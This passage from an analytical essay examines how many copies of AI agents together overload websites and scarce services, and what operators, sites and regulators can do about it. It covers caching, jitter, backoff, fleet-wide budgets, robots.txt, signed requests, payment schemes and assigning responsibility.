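A fleet-wide limit also needs a rule for whose tasks run first. Under first come, first served, a single customer who sets off 2,000 tasks can use two thirds of the hourly limit. Taking one task from each customer in turn prevents that. Users may exaggerate if asked how urgent their tasks are, but the operator can see whether a person is waiting at the screen or the task is a scheduled job.

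### One fetch for many copies

A copy of an agent can skip a request if it can reuse the result an earlier copy got. It is hard to tell from tests of single tasks how often copies across a fleet repeat each other's requests. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for repeats in 24 hours of records from two agents that real customers were using. One agent answered questions by searching the web and made 373,678 searches in 141,376 sessions. The other did office work and fetched 4,389 web pages in 2,386 sessions.

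About 27% of distinct search queries appeared more than once, and these made up 67.3% of all searches. For page addresses, the figures were 24% and 64%. The researchers then replayed the records with a cache that kept each result for ten minutes and returned it only for an identical query or address. They report that the cache eliminated 35.2% of redundant search calls and 11.65% of redundant page fetches.

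The word "redundant" changes the size of the result. The reported shares imply that about 55% of the searches repeated an earlier one, so if the cache removed 35.2% of those, it removed about 19% of all searches. The cache also saved 27 hours, or 19.3% of all search time, which confirms this reading. The same calculation for page fetches gives only about 6% of the total. The time saved on fetches, 16.5%, is higher than either reading would suggest and doesn't settle the question, so the cache removed somewhere between 6% and 12% of all fetches.

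For outside websites, the fetches matter more than the searches, and a reduction of this size would not have been enough for the site in the example. With 6% fewer requests from the copies, the origin would still get more than it can handle. With 12% fewer, it would just keep up, at nearly two seconds per request. Caching pages for longer would remove more fetches, but even a cache that kept everything all day could have removed at most the repeats, about 53% of the fetches. These figures are averages over many sites, but the reduction is much larger when thousands of users ask about the same page at the same time, which is when a small site most needs it.

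A cache alone doesn't help at the start of such a rush, because it has nothing to return until the first reply arrives. If 10,000 copies request the same page within a minute, they send about 167 requests each second. If the site answers in 300 ms, about 50 requests go out before the page is cached. If the site is already overloaded and takes ten seconds, about 1,670 go out. The fetching program can prevent this by merging identical requests, so that it sends only the first, makes the other copies wait and gives them all the same reply. If the first request fails, the waiting copies should also share the error, since otherwise each would send its own request.

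The same rush can recur when a stored page expires, if the operator keeps separate caches on many machines. High Scalability's *YouTube Strategy* describes how YouTube's engineers prevented this. They let a popular video's cached data expire at a random time between 18 and 30 hours, rather than after exactly 24, so that the machines didn't all recalculate it at once.

Caching can leave users with old information. Hua and Xiao point out that news and prices limit how long a cache can keep a page, and that refreshing pages at fixed intervals always leaves periods when the stored copy is out of date. The conflict between reducing load and staying current is sharpest during big events. According to Petrillo and Müller, readers then crowd onto one Wikipedia article while editors keep changing it, and each change removes the article from Wikimedia's own caches. An operator that kept its copy for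 ten minutes would reduce the load on the servers when it is heaviest, but its users could be reading a version up to ten minutes old.

A shared cache can also make a shortage worse. If the operator stores a clinic's calendar for ten minutes, every copy of the agent sees the same free slot at nine o'clock, even after somebody has taken it. The clinic gets fewer page requests but more failed bookings. An operator can safely share only pages that any visitor could open. Some web addresses, such as a link to somebody's reservation, contain a private code, and a cache that treats those pages as public could give one customer's details to another.

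### Spreading actions over time

Random delays, or jitter, are most useful for scheduled jobs. Suppose 10,000 users each have an agent that checks the same site every hour. If all the jobs start in the first ten seconds of the hour, the site receives an average of 1,000 first requests a second during that time. Spreading the start times evenly across the hour reduces the rate to about 2.8 a second.

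People usually schedule jobs for round times. Google's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron* explains that people who want a daily job usually set it for midnight, which is harmless on one computer but not when 30 teams in the same data center do it and each job starts thousands of workers. Google let its engineers write a question mark in place of the hour or minute, and the scheduler then picked a time by hashing the job's settings, which spread the jobs out. Launches remained very uneven, often because jobs had to run at a particular time. Wikimedia, which has problems with other people's bots, had the same trouble with jobs on its own servers. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Provide a means to introduce "skew" for scheduled jobs* lists midnight, the full hour and the half hour as the popular times.

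Several makers of agents already add such delays. Anthropic shifts the scheduled tasks of Claude Code, its programming agent, so that many sessions don't send requests to its models at the same moment. According to Anthropic, a task in the desktop app starts a few minutes late, always by the same amount. GitHub, the code-hosting service, lets developers schedule an agent to run "daily", and its *Schedule Syntax* says that the system then derives a fixed time, such as 5:43 a.m., from the path of the workflow's file. GitHub's *Fuzzy Schedule Time Syntax Specification* says the purpose is to prevent load spikes.

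OpenClaw, the agent that people run on their own computers, delays hourly jobs by up to five minutes. With the 10,000 hourly jobs, that delay would reduce the peak from 1,000 first requests a second to 33. But if each job then sent its 12 requests within a few seconds, the site would get 400 requests a second for five minutes, and it has spare capacity for only 30. The delay therefore seems too short to protect the site. It also doesn't apply to a daily job set for 7:00 a.m., when many people want their news, and users can switch it off. OpenClaw's developers can choose the default delay, but they can't see or limit the total number of requests from all users' agents.

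*Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, recommends giving each scheduled task a fixed delay instead of a new random one every time, because an overload then recurs in a pattern and engineers can find its cause more easily. However, a fixed delay also puts the same users last every time. That hardly matters for an hourly summary, but if a clinic releases its appointments at eight, a user whose agent always starts four minutes later might never get one.

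### Backoff after an error

When a request fails, a client can wait before it retries and double the wait each time, up to a maximum. This is capped exponential backoff. On its own it keeps the clients in step, since all those that failed together also return together. The usual remedy is to draw the wait at random:

*wait* = random(0, min(*cap*, *base* × 2ⁿ)),

where *n* is the number of retries already made. Redisson's *Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java* calls this "full jitter" and refers to a post that Brooker wrote in 2015.

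Suppose the retry delay starts at one second and doubles up to a cap of 60 seconds, and 5,000 copies fail at the same moment. Without jitter, all 5,000 retry one second later, and those that fail again retry two seconds after that. With full jitter, the first retries spread over one second, the next over two, and from the seventh on over 60. Each copy then retries every 30 seconds on average, so if none had succeeded, the 5,000 copies would still send about 167 attempts a second. Amazon's engineers met the same problem, with every client retrying constantly at the capped rate. In almost all cases they limit the number of retries, and they also use a token bucket, which lets clients retry freely while tokens remain and at a fixed rate afterwards.

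During a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, a group of Google's programs restarted without random waits, so together they overloaded the database they depended on, according to Vercel, a company that hosts websites. Engineers had to slow the restarts by hand. Recovery took about two hours and 40 minutes in the region where this happened and about 40 minutes elsewhere.

When a site asks clients to wait a given time, that request is a better guide than any formula on the client's side. Aerospike, a database company, advises clients to respect the request and add jitter on top. If a site asks for ten seconds, each copy should wait ten seconds plus a random amount, so that the copies don't all return at once.

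In a simulation by Brooker, backoff (waiting between retries) had almost no effect on a long overload when the number of clients was very large, because new clients that hadn't yet received an error kept arriving. It worked well for a few clients that each finished one request before starting another. Ten thousand copies with one task each are like the very large group. If all their requests pass through one budget, the fleet behaves like the small group, and an error that one copy receives slows the requests of all the others.

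### A legal duty to delay

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require car chargers to stagger their actions. A charger must wait a random time of up to 600 seconds, exact to the second, before it starts charging a car or changes the charging rate. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. The rules have applied in England, Wales and Scotland since 30 June 2022.

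The duty to delay has no stated reason, but Pod Energy's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations and what they mean* (2025), a guide from a charger company, says the regulations as a whole were meant to help manage the growing demand for electricity. The delay is needed partly because, under another rule, new chargers come with preset charging hours outside the weekday peaks, which the law defines as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. If 100,000 chargers drew 7 kilowatts each and all started at 10 p.m., the grid would have to supply another 700 megawatts at once. If the starts were spread over ten minutes, the increase would be about 70 megawatts a minute.

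No single charger could disrupt the grid, and an inspector who tested one would find nothing wrong, as with the Netgear router. The law still regulates each charger, because their combined demand depends on how all of them are built. It makes the seller responsible, since few owners would think of adding a delay themselves. Owners can cancel the delay each time, for example when they need to leave soon, unless that would risk somebody's health or safety. The rule works as long as most owners leave the delay on.

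The comparison has limits. The delay doesn't reduce the total electricity used, so a similar delay wouldn't relieve a shortage of appointments. The grid also has operators who plan for total demand, and someone can lengthen the delays remotely if ten minutes proves too short, but a small museum has no such planner. Still, the rule is a precedent for requiring random delays in a product that is harmless on its own.

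### Assigning scarce goods

When goods are in short supply, the operator can decide which copies try to get them. In the example of the 10,000 copies and 200 appointments, it would first collect the times that suit each user. One copy would then read the clinic's calendar, and the operator would match users to slots and send 200 copies to book one slot each. The clinic would get one request for the calendar and 200 bookings, instead of up to 10,000 of each. The other 9,800 users would know at once to look elsewhere.

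Matching everyone together also fills slots that a queue would waste. Suppose slots are free at nine, ten and eleven. Ann can come at any time, Ben only at nine, and Carla at nine or ten. If Ann's copy comes first and takes nine, Ben gets nothing. An operator that looks at all three requests gives Ben nine, Carla ten and Ann eleven.

If the clinic releases its appointments at eight and the operator spends ten minutes gathering requests, other patients may have taken the slots by then. The operator would have to collect requests from its users the evening before, along with substitutes for any slots that other patients book first.

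It is harder to decide how many of the appointments the fleet should take. An efficient operator could book all 200 within seconds, and patients who telephone the clinic would find it full. If 10,000 of the 12,500 people who want an appointment use the agent, a proportional share would be 160. But the operator knows only how many of its own users want one, and they might object to an agent that leaves 40 appointments for others. The operator also becomes responsible for choosing among its customers, who previously competed for themselves, and those it turns down can ask for its reasons instead of blaming bad luck. A lottery among equally urgent cases is easier to defend than a ranking by how much customers pay.

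### Limits on messages to one recipient

A cap on each sender doesn't protect a volunteer from 5,000 copies that send one bug report each, but the operator can count the messages its copies send to each recipient. The three volunteers in the earlier example have 15 hours a week between them. If the operator decides that its fleet may use a tenth of that, the fleet can send them six reports a week, assuming each takes 15 minutes to handle.

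With so few places, the operator has to choose its reports well, and it can compare bug reports before sending any. If the 5,000 reports describe only 20 different flaws, the operator can merge them into 20, which cuts the volunteers' work from 1,250 hours to five. Sending 20 reports at six a week takes about three and a half weeks, so the most serious flaws should go first, and a flaw that attackers could use right away should not have to wait.

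Comparing reports means the operator looks at what one user's agent found to decide what another user may send, which a security researcher may not want. If the project pays for reports, the operator must also decide who gets the money when 250 users' agents found the same flaw. Giving it to the user whose agent found the flaw first is simple, though the agents may have found it only seconds apart.

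Requests to stop have to go in the same shared record. When Guido van Rossum replied "Stop" to an AI Village agent, the reply reached only that agent's mailbox, but in a fleet such a reply has to stop every copy from writing to the sender. AI Village later banned unsolicited email, which in effect set a fleet limit of zero and required no counting.

A limit per recipient must not block ordinary correspondence. A doctor's office may get hundreds of emails a day from patients who use the same assistant, and the last patient has as much reason to write as the first. The limit should therefore cover only uninvited messages, and exempt replies and messages from the recipient's own customers. A recipient can also have several addresses, and a limit on only one would push messages toward the others. A software project, for example, may have a page for reports, a mailing list and its maintainers'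 private addresses.

### Adding copies in steps

An operator rarely knows a target's capacity, so it has to choose a budget without knowing how much is safe. It can start with a few copies and add more in steps while tracking the inverse of the mean time per request. In the queueing model, this equals the server's spare capacity, μ − λ, and each added copy reduces it by the same amount.

In the example, a request takes 33.3 ms with no copies running and 37.5 ms with 1,000, a difference that looks harmless. The inverses of these times are 30 and 26.7 requests a second, and a straight line through them reaches zero at 9,000 copies, where the site fails. A cautious operator could stop adding copies when the request time has doubled. In this model, the fleet is then using half the capacity that was spare before it arrived, whatever the size of the server.

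In practice, an operator's measurements also include the time data takes to travel to the site and back. If that is 150 ms, the whole request takes 183 ms at the start, and by the time this total has doubled, the fleet is using 85% of the spare capacity. The operator therefore has to subtract the travel time, which it can estimate by timing a request for a very small file. It should also add copies in small steps near the end, especially with servers that handle many requests in parallel. Even in the simple model, going from 4,000 copies to 8,000 raises the time from 60 to 300 ms, and the next doubling takes the site down.

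If the site starts returning errors, the fleet's shared budget should fall. Some engineers use a "circuit breaker", which stops all requests once errors pass a threshold, but the Amazon Builders' Library warns that circuit breakers are hard to test and can make recovery much slower. In a fleet, one false alarm would also cut off every user. A gentler approach is to halve the budget after errors and then raise it slowly, much as computers sharing an internet connection already adjust their sending rates.

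Gradual introduction is also useful for new versions of an agent, because an update can change what every copy buys. If an operator moves a tenth of its users to a new version each day, a seller sees the change in demand build up over ten days and can order more stock. A trial with only 1% of the fleet is good for finding mistakes in single tasks, but not this kind of harm. In the example, a hundred copies would add one request every three seconds to the site, too few for anyone to see the effect.

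### When the operator can't count its own fleet

All of these limits assume that the operator keeps one count of its actions. Large companies may not, because several of their teams can take the same data without knowing it, as Wikimedia's staff found. Suppose one team collects pages for training, another runs a search index and a third answers users' questions. Each sets a careful budget of 10 requests a second for the site in the example. Together they send 30, which is all the origin has to spare, and the queue grows without limit. Each team counts its own requests correctly but misses the company's total, just as a single copy misses the fleet's.

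A limit that covers all teams therefore has to be applied at a point that all their requests pass through. Uber does this for calls between its own services. Its limiter is part of the network layer that relays most of those calls, so teams can set limits without changing their programs, and another system updates the limits from past traffic. The whole platform handles hundreds of millions of requests a second, so the size of a fleet is no obstacle. But Uber had a strong reason to build the limiter, because it protects Uber's own services. A company that limits its outgoing requests in the same way has to do the work, while most of the benefit goes to other people's servers.

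A company that sells access to a model counts only the requests its own systems make. If its customers build agents that fetch pages with their own programs, each customer is a separate operator with its own count. Limiting their combined requests requires rules that the operators and the sites share.

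## Rules between agent operators and the sites they use

Suppose five companies each run a fleet limited to 8 requests a second at the mid-sized site from the queueing example. One fleet alone would raise the mean time per request from 33 to 45 ms. All five together add 40 requests a second to the 20 from people, but the origin can handle only 50, so the queue grows by 10 every second. If one company withdrew its fleet, the origin would still get 52 requests a second.

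Only the site's server receives all of these requests, so a rule for the total has to start there. Say the owner decides that agents may use 15 requests a second between them, which would keep the mean time at 67 ms. The owner then has to tell the operators, recognize their fleets and divide the 15 among them. Each existing mechanism does part of this job:

| Mechanism | What one side learns from it | Who has to cooperate |
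|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which pages a named program may open | The operator |
| "Too many requests", with a waiting time | That the site wants fewer requests now | The operator |
| Signed requests (Web Bot Auth) | Which operator sent a request | The operator signs, the site checks |
| Bulk downloads and feeds | The content itself, without page requests | Both |
| Payment per request | The price of a page | Both, and usually a middleman |
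| Proof-of-work gate | That the visitor's program can do a calculation | Nobody, because the site enforces it |

### robots.txt and the fetch made for one person

A site's robots.txt file lists programs by name and the paths each may or may not open. *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues), the 2022 standard for the file, asks crawlers to honor these rules but adds that they "are not a form of access authorization". A site that wants to keep a client out has to block it by other means.

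A site owner can use robots.txt to reduce load, for example by closing the search page and the booking calendar, where caches can rarely answer requests, and leaving plain pages open. But the standard has no way to limit the number of requests, so the same rule applies to the first copy of an agent and the ten-thousandth. Owners also tend to block AI programs from the whole site instead of from particular pages. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined the robots.txt files of 3,179 reputable news sites. When a site named an AI program, it blocked that program completely in 98.4% of cases.

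AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt covers a page request made to answer one person's question. OpenAI applies robots.txt to its training crawler, GPTBot, and its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot. It says "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, which opens pages when a user asks something, because a user initiated the action. OpenAI's earlier wording applied robots.txt to all three programs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Google likewise says its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules".

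Anthropic says that all three of its bots honor robots.txt, including Claude-User, which fetches pages to answer users' questions. A site that disallows Claude-User stops Claude from retrieving its pages for a user. Anthropic covers the browsers it hosts for agents in a separate document, so this promise may not apply when Claude drives a browser. Chen and colleagues note that xAI takes no position in its documentation.

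There is a good case for OpenAI's view. People may open any public page in a browser, and nobody expects the browser to read robots.txt first. If an assistant opens the page at a person's request, its visit may replace the person's own. The robots.txt standard's example of a crawler is a search engine's program that follows links to build an index, which is very different from opening one page.

Site owners can answer that the server does the same work whoever the page is for, and that an agent may open ten sites where a person would have opened two. Koster and colleagues describe crawlers only as "automated clients", which also fits fetchers, and don't mention user-triggered fetches. Chen and colleagues think robots.txt arguably covers a fetcher because it passes the page to software, whereas a browser shows it to the user. Many publishers evidently expect the file to apply, since between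 40% and 50% of the reputable news sites restricted each of several major AI programs, including the fetcher ChatGPT-User.

OpenAI's argument is convincing for a single visit, but it doesn't show that the site can serve ten thousand of them. Ten thousand people with browsers, who wouldn't read robots.txt either, could also overload the site, but an operator can slow its copies down in a way that nobody can slow a crowd. The total load therefore depends less on whether a fetch counts as crawling than on whether the operator will accept a limit. Neither company's policy offers the site such a limit. The site must accept all of OpenAI's user-triggered fetches or block them itself, and it can only allow or refuse Anthropic's.

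The closest thing to a limit on request rates is Crawl-delay, a nonstandard robots.txt line that sets a number of seconds between requests. Anthropic says it respects the line "where appropriate", and its example sets a delay of one second for its training crawler. The line lets a site limit a fleet's total request rate only if the operator applies the delay to the whole fleet, rather than to each copy separately. Even then, the site owner has to choose the delay without knowing how many operators will come. At one request a second each, five fleets would use a third of the 15 requests a second that the owner has set aside, and 40 fleets would take the site down.

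Changes to robots.txt also reach crawlers too slowly to help in a rush that lasts minutes, since the standard lets crawlers reuse an old copy for up to 24 hours. In an emergency, a site can answer requests for robots.txt with a server error, and crawlers must then treat the whole site as closed. But if the error code is in the 400s, crawlers may open anything. The code for "Too many requests" is 429, so on a literal reading, a site that refuses a request for robots.txt with that code gives the crawler permission to open every page.

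### Do crawlers follow the file?

Crawlers don't always obey robots.txt, even when nobody disputes that it applies. Taein Kim and colleagues (2025) found that scrapers complied less as a site's rules became stricter, and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file, as Chen and colleagues report. If stricter rules generally lead to less compliance, robots.txt works least well for the site owners who most need it. Jian Cui and colleagues (2025) studied how publishers write rules for AI companies' bots and also found cases of bots breaking them.

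Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues read the research more favorably. They describe the AI bots in Kim's study as moderately compliant and attribute some violations to programs that falsely used a known bot's name. They also cite Liu and colleagues' finding that the major AI crawlers generally respect the file. These accounts are compatible if the large companies' training crawlers mostly comply and disguised programs don't.

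A company may run both declared and undeclared crawlers. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) recounts Cloudflare's August 2025 accusation that Perplexity, an AI search company, fetched pages under undeclared names and from changing networks after sites had disallowed its declared crawler. A fleet of agents that opened only permitted pages would get a perfect score in a study of whether programs obey such restrictions, but it could still overload a site.

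### Asking clients to wait

A server that refuses a request can attach a Retry-After header that gives the waiting time before the next attempt. This suits sudden overload better than robots.txt does, because the server can send the header when the overload happens. The site can also use it to spread out the retries. If it has refused 5,000 requests and can handle 15 a second for agents, it can give each client a random wait between 0 and 333 seconds. The requests then return at about the rate the site has chosen, without any operator needing to know about the others.

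Clients don't have to comply, though, and in Chen and colleagues' tests none of the three companies' fetchers waited as asked. Operators also have a competitive reason not to comply. Suppose four of the five fleets cut their rate to 3 requests a second when the site asks, and the fifth stays at 8. The site stays up, with a mean response time of 100 ms, but the fifth fleet finishes more than twice as many tasks as any of the others. The operators that slowed down will notice that doing so mainly helped a competitor.

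Chen and colleagues suggest another header that would mark a request as essential or exploratory, so that an overloaded site could serve the pages an answer depends on and delay the rest. This header has the same weakness, because an operator loses nothing by marking every request essential. The site would have to limit each operator's essential requests, which requires knowing which operator sent each one.

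### Signed identity

Many sites limit the number of requests from each internet address, but a client that uses a new address for nearly every request, as xAI's fetcher does, never reaches the limit. The name a client sends doesn't reliably identify it either. Published address lists help sites identify bots from companies that want to be recognized. OpenAI publishes a separate list for each of its bots, so a site can tell a fetch for a ChatGPT user from one by the training crawler. According to PPC Land, Anthropic's list contained 23 unlabeled blocks of addresses in August 2026, so a site could confirm that a request came from Anthropic but not which bot sent it.

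Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a digital signature. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a known place on its website. Every request carries the operator's web address, the signature and a list of the parts the signature covers. The site fetches the published key once, stores it and checks each signature against it. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, Chowdhury reports. A companion draft would let an operator also publish its purpose and the request rate that sites should expect.

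With signatures, the site can count each fleet's requests across all its addresses and give the five companies 3 requests a second each, lending an idle fleet's share to a busy one. Equal shares work only when the operators are a few large companies. A company that signs under three web addresses would get three shares, and 10,000 people who run agents on their own computers would count as 10,000 operators.

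A signature may also identify the wrong party for setting limits. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists ChatGPT agent and Browserbase, a service that rents out browsers, among the first outside agents it counts as signed. Cloudflare chose them because end customers, not necessarily the companies, use these browsers. A limit on Browserbase therefore covers all its customers together, so one customer with a large fleet of agents can use it up.

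So far, operators gain little from signing their agents' requests. Cloudflare's own browser service signs its requests, but Cloudflare still always gives it a bot score of 1, the lowest on the scale. A site that blocks low scores will turn away an agent that signs but may serve one that poses as a person.

Sites could instead try to recognize agents that don't sign. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran six agent systems on a test site and recorded the timing of requests, how each program set up its connection, and its mouse and keyboard behavior. A classifier using four features told the agents, people and ordinary crawlers apart with 100% accuracy, but its F1 score was just over 60% after only three requests. A copy that fetches one page for one person may send a single request and leave no mouse movements.

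### Bulk copies and payment

An operator that holds its own copy of a site's content doesn't need to request the pages. Willison sees no excuse for crawling Wikipedia when it offers bulk downloads. The Wikimedia Foundation also sells large companies a service called Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies articles in bulk and sends updates as editors change them. The load then depends on the number of edits. If editors change an article 200 times during a big event, Wikimedia sends each operator 200 updates, however many people ask its agents about the article.

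A data feed suits an encyclopedia with its own engineers, but a small museum has nobody to run one. A feed also can't replace a clinic's booking system, because a copy of the calendar can't accept a booking.

More sites could be paid through systems like Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, in private trial since July 2025, which lets a site allow, block or charge each AI crawler that Cloudflare has identified. A crawler that has to pay receives code 402, "payment required", with a price, and Cloudflare collects the money. An operator that pays for every fetch can save money by reusing pages it has already fetched, which also reduces the load on the server. But the publisher is then paid only once for a page that may be used to answer many users, as Chen and colleagues point out.

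In July 2026 Cloudflare began experimenting with paying publishers when their content appears in an answer. These payments come closer to what the content is worth, but they remove operators' reason to reuse pages they have already fetched. An operator that fetches a page ten times for one answer would pay the same as one that fetches it once a day.

A fixed price per request also does not change with the load. Suppose an hour of a visitor's time is worth $20. When only people use the site in the queueing example, one more request adds 0.02 seconds to the others' waiting, worth about a hundredth of a cent. When 8,000 copies are also using it, one more request adds 4.2 seconds, worth 2.3 cents. A price of one cent would be about 90 times too high in the first case and less than half the right amount in the second. The price would have to rise with the traffic, and a task of 12 requests would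 then cost about 28 cents at the busy time. This would discourage some idle questions, but some users would be unable to afford important ones.

### terms.txt

Chowdhury's proposal combines identity, terms and payment without a middleman. A site publishes a file, terms.txt, that sets whether access is free, forbidden or for sale for each part of the site and each purpose. In Chowdhury's example, agents read articles for free and pay one cent per request for premium pages, while a company collecting training data pays a fifth of a cent per article and can't access the premium pages.

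A client signs its request and its stated purpose. The site checks that the signature is valid and new, that its own terms allow the purpose, and that any payment is good. It then returns a refusal, the price, or the page with a signed receipt. Chowdhury acknowledges that the signature proves who stated a purpose, but can't prove that the statement is true or control what the company later does with the page.

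The checks take little processing time. In a test on one processor core, verifying the operator's identity added 0.20 ms to a request, and the whole paid exchange added 0.65 ms. The origin server in the queueing example needs 20 ms per request, so the full exchange would add about 3%. Telling a client the price and refusing its request took 0.37 ms, so a site could turn away unpaid requests with little computation. These figures come from a prototype that has served no real traffic.

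The scheme has two gaps as a limit on total load. First, the file sets prices and permissions but no rate, so all five fleets could sign, state their purpose truthfully, pay, and still overload the site. A line for a rate would be easy to add. Second, each receipt belongs to one operator, so a shared cache must not store the response that carries it. If ten thousand copies sign their requests for the museum's opening hours, all ten thousand requests reach the origin server, whereas the cache could have answered unsigned ones. A site could avoid this by demanding signatures only for pages that no cache can store.

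### Gates

A site can also make every visitor's browser solve a puzzle before it serves a page. Anubis, an open-source program that sites run in front of their servers, sends the browser a piece of text. The browser has to find a number that, when combined with the text and run through a standard hash function, gives a result beginning with a set number of zeros. It can only do this by trial and error. Each digit of the result has 16 possible values, so *d* zeros take 16^*d* attempts on average, or 65,536 for four zeros. The site can check the answer by running the function once.

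Suppose a site sets each visitor a puzzle that a laptop, making a million attempts a second, solves in 0.07 seconds. An old phone making 50,000 attempts a second takes 1.3 seconds. If 10,000 copies of an agent share one rented processor core as fast as the laptop, solving the puzzle once each takes them 11 minutes in total and costs about a cent, at five cents an hour. To make each visit cost the operator even a tenth of a cent, the site would have to set a puzzle that takes 72 seconds on that core. The phone's owner would then wait 24 minutes.

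So the computation that the puzzle requires is not an effective deterrent. Gates like this mostly stop programs that don't run JavaScript, which probably explains much of why only 3% of requests got through at GNOME. None of the API fetchers that Chen and colleagues tested runs a page's scripts, so a gate would shut them all out, even when only one copy visits. An agent that drives a real browser passes the gate. The gate also keeps out people who have switched JavaScript off.

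Content delivery networks can apply the same access controls to many sites at once. Cloudflare announced that on domains added from 15 September 2026 it would block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertising, unless the owner chose otherwise. More than 20% of the web is behind Cloudflare, so its default works almost like a rule for all operators. The default depends on advertising rather than load, so it blocks even a single agent from a quiet page with ads but does not protect a museum site without them, however many agents visit. A network like Cloudflare's could still enforce a joint limit better than anyone else, because it handles every fleet's requests to a site and can measure how quickly the site's server responds. However, sites outside the network would get no protection, and one company would decide which agents get through.

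### Who is responsible when nobody breaks a rule

The newest rules for AI companies mostly concern what they do with content. Chowdhury notes that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect machine-readable copyright reservations. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) describes a working group on how AI models should use internet content. Search Engine World reports that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it would support a shared robots.txt signal against AI training, and that Anthropic began to recognize such a signal the same day. A site that uses the signal will still receive every fetch made for a user.

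None of these rules limits the number of requests that reach a site. The British regulations on car chargers address a combined load, but on the electricity grid. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues mention an argument that breaking robots.txt rules may have legal consequences. That wouldn't help the site in the example, because none of the five companies broke any.

The users are hard to blame, since each asked one question and had no way to know about the others. It is fair to expect the site's owner to cache plain pages and block bots from pages that take a lot of computing to serve, but a volunteer who runs a small site can't plan for fleets of agents that nobody announced.

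A model's developer often controls the behavior of agents outside its own fleet. If a thousand small companies build agents with the developer's fetching tool, its default settings determine how all those agents reuse pages, wait between requests and retry. Netgear had similar control over its routers, and it paid the University of Wisconsin after they flooded the university's time server with requests.

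The five operators are the hardest case. As with single copies, the site would still have failed if any one of them had stayed away, so a test based on what each company changed clears all five of an outage they plainly caused together. It seems better to hold each operator to duties it can perform alone: identifying its fleet, counting its requests to each site, and slowing down when the site asks. An operator that did this would not be at fault if the site still failed because of the others. An operator that hid its identity or ignored a request to slow down would be at fault, even if the site would have failed without it. Nobody would have to work out whose request made the site fail.

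This works only if the site sends a request, and many owners wouldn't know how. Web server software could be built to send the request automatically when pages slow down. People who run their own agents could meet the same duties without thinking about them if the software they install identifies itself and waits by default.
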